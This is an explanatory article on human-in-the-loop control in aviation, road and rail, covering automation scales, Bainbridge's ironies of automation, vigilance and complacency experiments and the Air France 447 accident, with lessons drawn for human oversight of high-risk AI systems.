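# Human-in-the-loop control in aviation, road and rail, and what carries over to high-risk AI systems

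## What human-in-the-loop control is and why it is hard

In human-in-the-loop control, a person takes part in, approves or can correct what an automated system does while it runs. The phrase comes from control engineering, where a loop is the cycle of measuring a process, comparing the measurement with a goal, acting on the difference and measuring again. A thermostat completes this cycle without a person. A pilot flying with the autopilot on, a metro driver whose train brakes by itself and a programmer who approves an AI coding agent's commands are each part of a loop that the machine could usually complete alone. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, call this person the operator.

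Operators stay in the loop largely because designers cannot foresee every fault, and someone has to notice and correct the automation's errors. Regulators and companies now rely on the same idea for AI. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes a human in the loop as a common recommendation in fields from healthcare to business, and the EU's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for high-risk AI systems. Aviation, rail and road transport have relied on human operators for far longer, and have a long record of how those operators fail.

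### Approving, watching and losing track

As control computers spread, operators went from moving levers and valves by hand to setting goals for an automated system, watching it and intervening. The engineer Thomas Sheridan called this supervisory control. For example, a pilot dials in a heading and an altitude, the autopilot moves the control surfaces, and the pilot checks the instruments to confirm that the aircraft goes where it should.

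A good way to distinguish control arrangements is by what happens when the operator does nothing. A machine that needs approval for each action stops, while one that acts unless the operator steps in carries on, so the operator's absence makes no difference until something goes wrong. Requiring approval seems safer in theory, but it is slow, and an operator who has approved two hundred actions may approve the next without reading it. Mitchell and colleagues discuss this habit under the name approval fatigue.

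Some systems leave people out of the loop by design. An airbag, for example, deploys without human approval because nobody could give it in time. Problems arise when an operator must still monitor a machine but has lost track of what it is doing. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem, in which people who have been watching instead of acting intervene more slowly or less well.

These positions overlap. Kaliardos (2022), in *Enough Fluff*, examined a scheme for future air taxis from his own agency, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). It places humans "within" the loop when they are in direct control, "on" the loop when they supervise, and "over" the loop when they are passive until the automation prompts them to act. He found no clear boundary between the categories. Pilots of today's aircraft already engage the autopilot, take manual control when they see a need and respond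 to alerts, so a single flight can involve all three.

### Scales of automation

Engineers have tried to define these arrangements with numbered scales. The oldest in wide use is the ten-level scale that Sheridan and William Verplank published in 1978. At level 1 the person does everything. At level 2 the computer offers a full set of options, at level 3 a short list, and at level 4 a single suggestion. At level 5 it carries out the suggestion only if the person approves. At level 6 it allows a limited time for a veto and then goes ahead, so not responding now counts as approval. At levels 7 to 9 it acts first and reports afterwards, always at level 7, only when asked at level 8, and only when its own program calls for a report at level 9. At level 10 it acts without involving the person at all.

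A single number cannot describe a system that automates only some parts of a job, so Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, rated four functions separately: gathering information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. A car's collision warning automates the first two and leaves the driver to decide and brake, while automatic emergency braking automates all four. Their model starts from the observation that automation changes what people do rather than merely reducing their work.

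Road and rail each have their own automation scale. The road scale comes from SAE International, an engineering standards body, while urban railways use the grades of automation. The levels on the two scales are numbered similarly but do not correspond.

| Number | Road: SAE level | Rail: grade of automation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The driver does all the driving, perhaps with warnings | The driver runs the train on sight |
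| 1 | The car steers or controls its speed; the driver does the rest | The driver runs the train; equipment enforces signals or speed limits |
| 2 | The car steers and controls its speed; the driver watches the road throughout | The train runs itself between stations; a driver stays in the cab |
| 3 | The car drives in set conditions; the driver must resume on request | No driver in the cab; an attendant travels on board |
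| 4 | The car drives in set conditions and reaches a safe state without a driver's help | The train runs with no staff on board |
| 5 | The car drives wherever a person could | (no such grade) |

Kaliardos objects to reducing driving automation to a few levels. He takes three driving functions (speed, steering and response to events), gives each a normal and a fallback mode, and adds the question of who judges whether conditions suit the function. This gives 12 states, or 24 if deciding is separated from acting, compared with SAE's six levels. When the FAA approves an aircraft design, its specialists assess the functions one by one rather than by level, because levels hide the detail they need. Levels also hide detail about the operator's work, since a higher level means that the machine does more but doesn't show whether a person can do what remains.

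### Bainbridge's argument

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that the work automation leaves to the operator, watching the machine and occasionally acting, is harder than it looks. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is only five pages long, but human-factors researchers still cite it as the starting point of the subject. It deals mainly with chemical plants and other process industries, with some examples from the flight deck. Bainbridge used "irony" to mean an outcome directly opposite to the one people expect.

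She starts with a designer who thinks people are unreliable. He automates whatever he can and leaves the operator the tasks he could not work out how to automate. The operator then has to monitor the automation and take over when it fails.

Taking over requires skill, and skill fades without use. Bainbridge cites studies of process operators who had to move a plant to a new setting. Experienced operators made few adjustments and the plant moved smoothly, while inexperienced operators made it swing back and forth around the target. An expert who has spent years watching the plant may now control it like a beginner. This loss matters because the operator takes over only when something is already wrong and the plant needs unusual handling.

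Knowledge of the plant also fades without use. People recall what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the results, which classroom teaching cannot replace. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of monitors who had once been manual operators, and that the next generation would never acquire those skills.

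An operator also needs an up-to-date picture of the process. Manual operators used to come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. By the time they took over, they had predictions and partly formed decisions as well as readings. An operator called in by an alarm has had no such preparation, and must either act on very little information or spend time finding out what is happening.

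Monitoring is difficult too. People cannot keep close watch on a display where almost nothing happens, so an alarm has to do it, and then someone must notice when the alarm fails. Some plant managers made operators keep a log, but this is a poor remedy because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it. In 1985 a China Airlines Boeing 747 lost power in one engine, and the autopilot compensated by lowering the left wing, which hid the problem from the crew. When they disconnected the autopilot, the aircraft rolled to the right and fell into a steep descent.

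Finally, Bainbridge argued that the operator cannot verify the computer's decisions as they come, because the computer was given the job for deciding faster than a person and weighing more factors. The operator can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable, but if human judgement had been good enough for that, there would have been less reason to install the computer. She called this kind of checking an impossible task. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

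She recommended that a system stop automatically where stopping is simple and cheap. A person can take over if the process can keep running for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening. Failures that unfold within seconds need a reliable automatic response, and if engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the plant. She also proposed a short period of manual control in every shift, simulator practice, and automation whose failures are obvious. Much of the later dispute about human oversight concerns how much time a person has to intervene.

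Bainbridge argues from other people's studies and reports no experiment of her own. Some of the evidence she cites favours automation. Ephrath and Young found that people controlled a single loop better by hand, but that overall control was better with an autopilot in the busy setting of a cockpit simulator. Bainbridge concluded that aids work best when the load is high. Her remedies also deserve some suspicion, because *The ironies of ‘human factors’* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) extends her term to training, procedures and design, the field's standard answers, each of which can enlarge the problem it was supposed to reduce.

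### Watching for rare events

The best-documented part of Bainbridge's argument is the claim about monitoring, which rests on wartime research. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) recounts how the British psychologist Norman Mackworth was commissioned in 1943 to find out why airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. He imitated the job in a laboratory, using a pointer that moved round a blank dial in equal steps, one a second. Participants had to report when it occasionally jumped a double step. *Mackworth’s clock is still ticking* (Shalev) gives the rate as 12 double steps in 20 minutes. Some participants watched for one hour, some for two hours, and some for two half-hours with a half-hour break between them.

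People detect fewer rare events the longer they watch for them, a decline called the vigilance decrement. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review chapter from the US National Academies on the crews of armoured vehicles, reports that detection fell by about 10 percent after the first 30 minutes of a two-hour watch and then declined more slowly. A half-hour break fully restored performance, and a telephone message urging the participant to try harder improved it sharply. Telling participants in advance that signals would be more likely at a certain stage made no difference.

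Bainbridge concluded from this work that people cannot watch effectively for more than half an hour, which is a stronger claim than the data support. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of such studies, reproduces curves from three laboratories in which people detected roughly 67 to 85 percent of signals at the start and still detected 50 to 75 percent at the end. But those signals came about 30 times an hour. Autopilots fail far less often than that, and the review chapter reports that people detect fewer signals, and detect them more slowly, as signals become rarer.

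Researchers use two figures to measure how well an operator detects signals, because counting detections alone would give a perfect score to someone who raises the alarm at everything. The hit rate is the share of real signals that the operator reports, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless events that the operator reports as signals. Suppose an inspector checks 1,000 castings, of which 10 have cracks, and rejects 8 of the cracked ones and 99 of the 990 sound ones. The hit rate is 80 percent and the false-alarm rate is 10 percent. Even with these rates, only 8 of the 107 rejected castings have a crack.

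With both figures, one can ask why detection falls. The watcher may become worse at telling signals from noise (a loss of sensitivity) or more reluctant to report a doubtful case (a stricter criterion), which lowers both hits and false alarms. In 1963, Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory found a stricter criterion, while Jane Mackworth and M. M. Taylor found a loss of sensitivity. *The vigilance decrement* follows the dispute to the present and finds it not fully settled. Its summary of recent work leans away from sensitivity and adds a simpler possibility, that people stop looking for a while. Hemmerich and colleagues report recent studies in which only the stricter criterion and lapses of attention reliably predicted the decline. If that is right, a sharper display will help less than one might hope, since the watcher could have seen the signal but either was not looking or did not report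 it.

### Trust, understanding and modes

Automation complacency means checking an automated system less than its failure rate warrants, usually because it has been reliable. For example, a pharmacist whose dispensing machine has filled every bottle correctly for a year stops reading the labels. Complacency can build up over months and affect even a rested operator, whereas attention tires within an hour.

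Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice when it is wrong, or to miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. A writer using a spell-checker can make both errors, accepting a wrong correction without checking a dictionary and missing a misspelt name because it was not underlined. Complacency and automation bias overlap, and some researchers treat them as two forms of the same fault.

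An operator who takes over control needs situation awareness, which the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley divided into three levels: perceiving what is there, understanding what it means, and foreseeing what comes next. For example, a driver sees brake lights ahead, understands that the traffic has stopped, and foresees reaching the queue in four seconds. A driver who has just looked up from a phone may see the brake lights at once but still be working out what they mean when the four seconds are over.

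Mode confusion means acting on a false belief about which mode the automation is in and what it will do. It can happen even to an operator who is paying full attention. Many cars have one cruise-control mode that holds a set speed and another that also keeps a distance from the car in front. A driver who thinks the second mode is on when the car is in the first will watch the gap close, wait for the car to slow down, and brake late.

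### What reliability buys

All of these problems except mode confusion tend to grow as the automation improves, because failures become rarer and the operator has less practice and less reason to look. A short sum shows how much this can matter:

uncaught failures = failure rate × (1 − share caught)

If a system fails once in 1,000 operations and its operator catches 90 percent of the failures, one failure gets through in every 10,000 operations. Suppose engineers then make the system ten times as reliable, so that it fails once in 10,000 operations, and the operator, who now rarely sees a failure, catches only 20 percent. One failure then gets through in every 12,500 operations, which is only a 20 percent reduction. If the operator had still caught 90 percent, it would have been one in every 100,000.

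These numbers are invented, and laboratory experiments on monitoring automation are needed to measure how far the share of failures caught really falls. The calculation also assumes that all failures are equally harmful and equally easy to spot, which makes the improved system look better than it is if engineers have removed the obvious faults first. It can still be used to find the break-even point. With a tenfold improvement, the operator can stop catching failures altogether and no more get through than before. With a fivefold improvement, the operator must catch at least half of the remaining failures, or more will get through than with the old system.

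## Laboratory experiments on monitoring automation

Making automation more reliable brings its full benefit only if operators keep catching the same share of the remaining failures. Psychologists have measured that share in the laboratory since about 1990. In a typical experiment, volunteers use a personal computer that simulates a few of a pilot's tasks, one of which is automated and fails on a schedule set by the experimenters.

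### Three tasks on one screen

The best-known simulation shows three tasks in separate windows. In the tracking task, the participant uses a joystick to keep a drifting target in the centre of its window. In the fuel management task, the participant keeps the fuel in two main tanks at a set level by switching pumps on and off, and the pumps occasionally stop working for a minute. The third window shows four engine gauges for temperature and pressure. Their pointers wobble around the middle of the scale, and when one shifts away from it, the participant has to press a key to correct the fault.

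In the experiments on complacency, participants do tracking and fuel management by hand while a computer monitors the gauges. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes one such experiment with 24 adults. Sixteen gauge faults occurred every ten minutes. When the automation detected a fault, a red light came on and the computer corrected the fault in four seconds. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice that the pointer had moved. The participants knew that the automation was imperfect, and the experimenters told them to concentrate on the other two tasks but to deal with any fault the computer missed.

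For one group, the automation's reliability never changed. It caught 14 of the 16 faults in every ten-minute block for half of the group and 9 for the other half. For the second group, it switched between those two rates every ten minutes. The automation therefore missed the same number of faults on average in both groups, and only its consistency differed. Everyone completed twelve blocks over four half-hour sessions, and the experimenters switched the gauge automation off without warning for the last two blocks.

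In the first block the two groups did not differ significantly. From the second block on, the group with changing reliability caught significantly more of the faults the automation missed, and after the fourth block it was catching over 80 percent. The group with constant reliability stayed at a low level until the automation stopped altogether, then improved but never caught up. Both groups did equally well at tracking and fuel management, so the better monitors had not neglected their other work. The journal article *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) covers 40 people in two experiments and reports that the gap appeared after about 20 minutes under automation.

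Parasuraman's team had predicted this from the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea that people who repeatedly encounter something in the same form settle on a view of it early and stop revising it. Participants who saw the automation's reliability rise and fall never settled on a fixed view of it. The finding is more useful for explaining complacency than for preventing it, since nobody would make a real system erratic to keep its operators attentive.

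A less expected result was that participants whose automation missed seven faults in every block caught about the same share of them as those whose automation missed two. If that share stays the same, reducing the automation's misses from seven to two also reduces the faults that nobody catches by a factor of 3.5, so complacency does not offset any of the improvement. In this experiment, automation with constant reliability made people poor monitors whether that reliability was high or low. However, the subgroups were small, and even the better automation missed one fault in eight, so the experiment cannot show what happens when failures are rare.

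In the second of the 1993 experiments, monitoring the gauges was the only task. Detection was very efficient, and it made no difference whether reliability was constant or changing. A participant with nothing else to do can keep looking at the gauges, and a displaced pointer is visible for several seconds. When participants also have to do a continuous tracking task, every look at the gauges reduces their tracking accuracy somewhat, and looking seems less worthwhile the longer the automation works as expected. On this account, complacency is a way of dividing attention between tasks, unlike the vigilance decrement, which appears even when monitoring is the only task.

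*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments up to then, also concludes that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. It also reports that complacency affects experts as well as beginners and that simple practice does not overcome it.

### What an imperfect aid adds and removes

The gauge automation in those experiments corrected faults by itself, but many real systems only give advice. The psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues studied the errors people make with such systems and divided automation bias into two kinds. People make errors of omission when they miss a problem the aid did not flag, as when a programmer overlooks a defect in AI-written code because every test passed. They make errors of commission when they follow the aid's wrong advice.

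*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who had an automated aid with people who had none. The figures come from *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA. Eighty students flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes each. They tracked a target, watched gauges and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half had an aid that announced these events and told them which button to press. Across 100 events, the aid stayed silent six times and gave a wrong instruction six times. Skitka's team had told the students that the aid could fail but that the gauges and the map were always right.

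| Average per participant | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Unannounced events missed, out of 6 | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 | 3.92 | (none given) |
| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Students with the aid missed about 41 percent of the events that it failed to announce. Those without it missed only 3 percent of the same events, so the events were easy to see. (Skitka's discussion section gives the aided students' accuracy on these events as 65 percent, but the figures in the table average 59 percent.) Errors of commission, in which students followed the aid's wrong instructions, were even more common. Nearly a quarter of the aided students followed all six wrong instructions, although they could have caught each one by glancing at the gauges or the map.

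In the 1999 experiment, participants with the aid gave about five more correct responses in 100 than those without it. The aid prevented about 11 errors per person on the 88 events where it worked, but it caused about two extra errors of omission and four of commission. The article's summary says that participants without the aid outperformed those with it, which is true of the events the aid failed to announce but not of the task as a whole. Whether the aid is worth using depends on how harmful each kind of error is. If it handles the routine events and goes wrong mainly on the unusual ones, the errors it causes may be worse than those it prevents.

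On average, the students underestimated the aid's reliability, guessing that it announced 81 percent of events when it actually announced 94 percent. They made more errors if they felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the task. Together, these results suggest that telling operators a system's true reliability would not be enough to make them check it.

### Two people instead of one

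Aircraft have long carried two pilots partly so that one can catch what the other misses. In *Automation bias and errors*, Skitka (2000) asked whether a second person also protects against automation bias. According to the NASA report on the experiment, 144 students worked as 48 pairs and 48 individuals. In each pair, the "pilot" did the tracking and pressed all the buttons. The "co-pilot" helped watch for events while working through a sheet of 75 multiplications, which stood in for navigation and radio work.

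On average the participants missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Pairs did not do significantly better than individuals on either count. If two people each miss 31 percent of events independently, they should both miss the same event only about 10 percent of the time, or 0.6 events out of six. Evidently the pairs did not watch independently. They shared a screen and an aid, and each person could leave the checking to the other, which psychologists call social loafing. Skitka cites an earlier experiment in which people watching for brief flashes in groups of three made more than twice as many errors as people working alone.

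This is a weaker test of an airline crew than it may seem, because the pairs had practised together for only five minutes and nobody had taught them how to divide the checking. Skitka mentions a parallel NASA simulation in which two-person crews of real pilots also showed automation bias, but that study had no single pilots for comparison. The evidence therefore shows that adding a person doesn't remove the problem by itself, but not how much trained cross-checking would help.

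### Recovering after a failure

An operator who notices a failure must then take over. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris studied this step in 1995. They had people make navigation decisions with an expert system, a program that gives advice from stored rules, and then made the system fail. Before the failure, some people decided alone, some shared the decisions with the program to varying degrees, and some left every decision to it. After the failure, people who had been less involved took longer to decide and had poorer situation awareness. They could still report the facts in front of them but understood less of what those facts meant. Endsley and Kiris attributed this to the shift from working something out to watching a program do it.

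*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), a later paper by Endsley and David Kaber, compared many more arrangements on a simulated control task. The scale, which Endsley describes in *Flight Crews & Modern Aircraft*, a lecture to the Royal Aeronautical Society, has ten levels. It divides the work into monitoring, generating options, selecting one and carrying it out, each of which can be done by the person, the computer or both.

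In normal operation, people performed better when the computer carried out the actions and worse when it helped to generate the options, probably because weighing a machine's suggestions adds to the work of thinking up one's own. After a failure, people recovered most slowly if they had been able to queue up tasks in advance for the computer. They had made the decisions themselves, but some time earlier, and had then stopped following events. An operator can therefore drop out of the loop while still formally in charge of every decision.

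### Handing the task back

*Adaptive Automation* (Inagaki, 2003) lists the traditional ways of dividing work between people and machines: give each function to whichever does it better, automate everything possible, or choose the cheapest split. These methods fix the division in advance, whereas adaptive automation lets it change during operation. Researchers hoped that this would keep operators practised and involved without overloading them.

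In 1996, Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy used the three-task simulation to test whether a short period of manual control reduces complacency. For the first 40 minutes the computer monitored the gauges, and every group caught few of the faults it missed. One group then monitored the gauges by hand for ten minutes. In a second group, only people whose monitoring had fallen below a set standard did so. A third group continued as before. After the computer resumed monitoring, the first two groups caught significantly more of its failures than they had earlier, while the third did not improve. This supports Bainbridge's advice to give operators a short period of manual control in every shift.

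The drawback was that people had to do all three tasks at once for ten minutes. The experiment also continued for only about 40 minutes afterwards, so it does not show how often an operator would need a period of manual control over a working day. It also does not show why the manual period helped. People may have relearned what a fault looks like, or the change of routine may have made them pay fresh attention to the automation.

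Adaptive automation can also take a task off people who are too busy. The 1992 report by Parasuraman and colleagues includes an experiment of this kind. Again, 24 people took part, in four groups of six. Three groups alternated between ten minutes of doing everything by hand and ten minutes with one task automated. For example, automating the tracking made people quicker and more accurate on the gauges. The benefit faded over the four rounds as people became more practised, and returning to manual control did no lasting harm to performance.

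The participants supervised the automated task only loosely. The experimenters built small lapses into the automation, such as a slow drift of the target, and afterwards asked people which ones they had noticed. Participants reported half of the lapses in tracking, 40 percent in gauge monitoring and a quarter in fuel management.

Ballas (1992) points to a further difficulty with automation that switches on and off. When the workload falls, the pilot has to resume a task that has changed in the meantime, and it is hard to design an interface that makes this possible. The 1992 experiment was unlikely to detect the problem because its switches came at regular ten-minute intervals, whereas a cockpit system that reacted to workload could return a task when the pilot did not expect it.

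### Warnings and staged failures

The simplest remedy is to tell operators to check the automation. Skitka's experiment with pairs and individuals tested several versions of this. Some students were told that they could verify the aid's instructions, and others were told that they had to. Another group also heard about errors of omission and commission and how to avoid them. Half of all the students saw the word "Verify" on the screen with every instruction.

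Neither the on-screen reminder nor the order to verify had any effect. The explanation of the two errors did help students resist wrong instructions. Those who received it followed 2.59 of the six on average, compared with 3.84 for those with ordinary training. The explanation was easy to give, but it still left students following more than two in five of the wrong instructions, and it did not reduce errors of omission. This makes sense because a wrong instruction gives the operator something to check, whereas catching an unannounced event requires the operator to keep looking when the aid gives no alert, which takes attention away from other tasks.

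A stronger form of training lets people experience the failures. In 2008 Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey had 24 people run a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed faults and recommended repairs. Participants could check each diagnosis against the plant's readings. The experimenters measured complacency directly, by comparing the readings people looked at with those they needed, instead of inferring it from missed failures. The experimenters warned everyone that the aid could be wrong, but only some participants saw wrong diagnoses during training.

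Participants who had seen the aid give wrong diagnoses during training later checked more of the necessary readings, though still not all of them. When the aid later gave a false diagnosis, the participants who followed it were those who had checked least, but some who checked too little did not follow it. Staged failures thus reduced complacency but did not eliminate it. Extra checking also takes time, which matters when a fault is getting worse. Training can only stage failures that somebody has thought of, so it may leave people less ready for others.

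### Does more automation always make recovery worse?

Endsley's results raise the question of whether a designer must choose between good routine performance and good recovery. In *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues (2013) combined the results of 18 experiments. They ranked arrangements by degree of automation, which rises when a machine does more of a given function or takes on a later function in the four-stage sequence from gathering information to acting.

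As the degree of automation increased, routine performance improved and workload tended to fall, but situation awareness and performance after a failure got worse. These losses were most likely when automation went from analysing information to choosing the action. Researchers nicknamed this pattern the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder. It has become a standard finding, and Johnson (2025) still presents it as a clear trade-off.

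The ranking of levels in Endsley's ten-level scale of automation does not fit all the evidence well. At the third-lowest level, the person decides everything and the computer carries out the resulting batch of tasks. If queuing tasks in advance slows recovery the most, then recovery does not necessarily get steadily worse as automation increases. It may depend more on how long ago the person last had to think about the situation.

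Jamieson and Skraaning, who study nuclear control rooms, went further and questioned whether such predictions apply to complex work. Responding to a critique by Kaber, they agreed that researchers should move from constrained, artificial tasks to the problems that designers of real systems face. The models behind the scales describe how one person processes information. They leave out teamwork and trust, which also affect the outcome in a control room.

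The two then tested the prediction with trained operators in a realistic simulator of a nuclear control room. They did not find the trade-off, and concluded that it might not hold in complex workplaces. Wickens, Onnasch and two colleagues replied in 2020 that the experiment was not a proper test because it used an unsuitable kind of automation, did not measure routine performance and assessed situation awareness poorly. They added that it may have had too few participants to detect an effect, and that the operators' own ratings supported the trade-off.

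These are serious objections to treating the nuclear result as a refutation, but the trade-off still lacks a clear demonstration with experienced crews on a realistic system. A designer has good reason to expect that recovery could suffer when a machine starts choosing the actions. However, knowing the degree of automation is a poor substitute for making the actual system fail in a simulator and timing how long trained operators take to recover.

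### From student sessions to real operations

The failure rates in these experiments are far higher than those of real aircraft. In the 1992 complacency experiment, the better automation missed 12 faults an hour and the worse one missed 42. The aid in Skitka's experiment made 12 mistakes in 67 minutes. An airline pilot may fly for years before a particular system fails.

This could bias the results in either direction. Rarer failures are harder to catch, so real monitoring could be worse than the laboratory figures suggest. The first failure is probably the hardest to catch because, as Onnasch and Wickens note, it follows a long period in which the automation has worked properly. An average over dozens of failures in one afternoon mostly measures how well people monitor a system they already know fails. On the other hand, the students had only minutes of practice and nothing to lose, while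 pilots have years of training and their lives at stake, so pilots may do better. Studies have found complacency in experts too, so experience alone is unlikely to solve the problem, but that finding doesn't show how large the problem is among them.

The sessions were also too short to show the loss of manual skill over years of automated flying, though two hours at a screen were enough to show attention shifting away from a gauge. Parasuraman and colleagues suggested in 1992 that complacency could limit performance even with automation that is 99 to 100 percent reliable, but their experiment tested reliability only up to 87.5 percent. Evidence about systems that almost never fail therefore has to come mainly from accidents and operating records.

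## Air France 447 and pilots' loss of manual skill

On the night of 31 May 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 took off from Rio de Janeiro for Paris with 228 people on board. Less than four hours later, its autopilot disconnected over the Atlantic, and within four and a half minutes the aircraft hit the sea, killing everyone. The BEA, France's air accident investigation authority, needed almost two years to recover the flight recorders from the seabed. Its *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) describes second by second what happened when a very reliable system handed control to trained professionals without notice.

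### From autopilot to stall

The flight carried three pilots so that they could take turns resting. The captain left the cockpit at about two o'clock, ten minutes before the failure, and two co-pilots stayed at the controls. The co-pilot in the right-hand seat, with 807 hours on this type of aircraft, was the pilot flying, who handles the aircraft. His colleague, with 4,479 hours on the type, was the monitoring pilot, who checks the flight path and deals with faults.

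An A330 calculates its airspeed using three Pitot probes, forward-facing tubes that measure the pressure of the oncoming air. On Flight 447, ice crystals probably blocked them. The measured speeds no longer agreed, so the autopilot and the automatic thrust control disconnected. The flight controls also switched to a backup mode called alternate law, which lacked the usual protection against stalling. A wing stalls, or loses lift, when it meets the air at too steep an angle, and the pilot has to lower the nose to recover.

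| Time after the autopilot disconnected | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The aircraft rolls to the right; the pilot flying takes the controls and pulls the nose up |
| 5 seconds | The stall warning sounds briefly |
| 11 seconds | The monitoring pilot says that they have lost the speeds |
| 31 seconds | The left-hand airspeed display recovers; the aircraft is near 37,000 feet and climbing |
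| 46 seconds | The stall warning starts again and sounds for 54 seconds; the pilot flying selects full thrust and keeps pulling the nose up |
| About 1 minute 40 seconds | The captain returns and the stall warning stops; the aircraft is falling at about 10,000 feet a minute |
| 4 minutes 23 seconds | The aircraft hits the sea |

The stall warning stopped because the computers treated readings of the wing's angle to the air as invalid when the measured airspeed was below 60 knots, and they could not trigger the warning without a valid angle. The aircraft was by then so deeply stalled that its measured airspeed had dropped below that limit. When the pilot flying lowered the nose, which was the correct response to the stall, the readings became valid and the warning sounded again. On at least two occasions he reacted by pulling back, and the warning stopped.

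The crew had much less than four minutes to recover control. The aircraft left the range of conditions in which it could fly normally within a minute of the autopilot disconnecting, and in the BEA's view it was doubtless too late to recover by the time the captain returned. The original fault was also brief, with the left-hand airspeed display wrong for 29 seconds and the right-hand one for at most 61 seconds. Even in alternate law, very small pitch inputs on the stick would have kept the aircraft in roughly level flight for a while.

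### What the recorders could not show

The recorders show what the pilots did with the controls, but not why. The BEA could explain the first sharp pull as a startled reaction, but found it harder to explain why the pilot flying kept pulling. It ruled out an awkward seat position with reasonable certainty, but left other explanations open. He may have been concentrating on the roll, or carrying out a climb he had wanted to make earlier. He may also have feared that the aircraft was flying too fast; he later said he had the impression of speed and tried to extend the airbrakes.

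Another possible influence was the flight director, a pair of bars on the main display that show the pilot where to steer. The bars disappeared and came back several times, and just before the long stall warning they were set for a climb of 1,400 feet a minute. The investigators thought the pilot flying probably tried to follow the bars, but they had to reconstruct the bars' positions because the recorder did not store them.

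The BEA found that the co-pilots had never trained to fly by hand at high altitude. They could not have lost a skill they never acquired, so the accident is better evidence of a gap in training than of lost skill, though both may have played a part. Later accounts often go further than the BEA and treat the accident as proof that automation makes pilots forget how to fly. An internal Air France review had found that some long-haul pilots had poor handling skills. Long-haul flying gives little practice, and in the 30 days before the accident the pilot flying had spent 61 hours in the air and made one landing.

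### Why the handover failed

The autopilot had been correcting for light to moderate turbulence until it disconnected. The crew noticed the disconnection alarm before the false speeds, so they took control without knowing what was wrong. The BEA considered their surprise normal for any crew. The pilots had to steady the aircraft and work out the cause at the same time, and each task distracted them from the other.

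The cockpit displays gave the pilots little help in identifying the cause. A central screen listed consequences, such as the loss of automatic thrust, but no message showed that the airspeeds disagreed. One message gave a maximum speed and no minimum, which could suggest that flying too fast was the main danger. An alert about the aircraft's altitude sounded for 34 of the first 46 seconds. Neither pilot ever mentioned the stall warning. They may not have recognised it in that noise, or may have dismissed it as false.

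Air France trained its pilots for unreliable airspeed, and all three pilots on Flight 447 had done the simulator exercise in the 15 months before the accident. But the exercise simulated the problem just after take-off, with the normal flight controls and no alarms. The two co-pilots had practised approaching a stall at about 10,000 feet, knowing that the warning was coming. At cruising altitude the margin between normal flight and a stall is much smaller, and during the accident the crew also had a screen full of messages that the exercise had not included.

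Coordination also broke down. The captain had not clearly named a deputy, and the less experienced co-pilot was implicitly in command while the other took the lead. The monitoring pilot noticed the climb and told his colleague several times to descend, but never gave a target pitch angle or altitude. He then went back to the fault messages. Each pilot on an Airbus has a separate sidestick and cannot easily see the other's inputs, and the pilot flying did not say what he was trying to do. When the monitoring pilot later took over the controls, the pilot flying took them back almost at once without saying anything.

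Other crews had made some of the same mistakes. The BEA compared 17 similar events and found that crews rarely used the procedure for unreliable airspeed, and that many who heard a stall warning thought it made no sense. Air France, Airbus and the regulators had known about blocked probes, but they believed the written procedure limited the risk, because no known case had led to a large departure from the flight path. Those flights had stayed safe even though their crews rarely followed the procedure, so the failure to follow it went unnoticed. Flight 447 differed from them in its long climb.

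The investigators concluded that the aircraft's safety case rested on the assumption that the crew would first steady the aircraft, then quickly identify the fault and find the right procedure. The second step depends on the first, so once the pilots had lost control of the flight path, they had no chance of understanding the fault.

### Which skills fade

Bainbridge predicted that operators of automated systems would lose both their manual skill and their knowledge of the process. A 1971 experiment had already suggested that the two fade at different rates. Pilots who had not flown for four months could still handle the controls well but were much worse at remembering procedures and keeping track of their position.

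Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested whether the same holds for pilots who fly regularly but leave most of the work to automation. In a full simulator, 16 active Boeing 747-400 pilots, averaging nearly 18,000 flying hours, flew with the autopilot, then by hand with the flight director, then by hand without it. Only two of the 16 ever practised with both aids off in normal service.

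The pilots mostly handled the aircraft well. While approaching the airport area, they missed an assigned speed by more than 10 knots in 4 of 48 cases with the autopilot, 11 of 48 when flying by hand with the flight director, and 7 of 48 when flying by hand without it. These differences were not statistically significant, though with only 16 pilots, a moderate effect could easily have gone undetected. When the pilots had to break off a landing and climb away, they missed the speed in 12 of 32 cases with the flight director and only 2 of 32 without it. With the flight director, they steered by hand while the automatic throttle managed the engines, which may have been harder than controlling both themselves.

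The pilots did much worse at the thinking that manual flight requires. Without the navigation computer, only one of the 16 completed the arrival, the approach and the climb away without a significant error. Seven missed the point where they should have abandoned the approach, and three descended below the minimum altitude.

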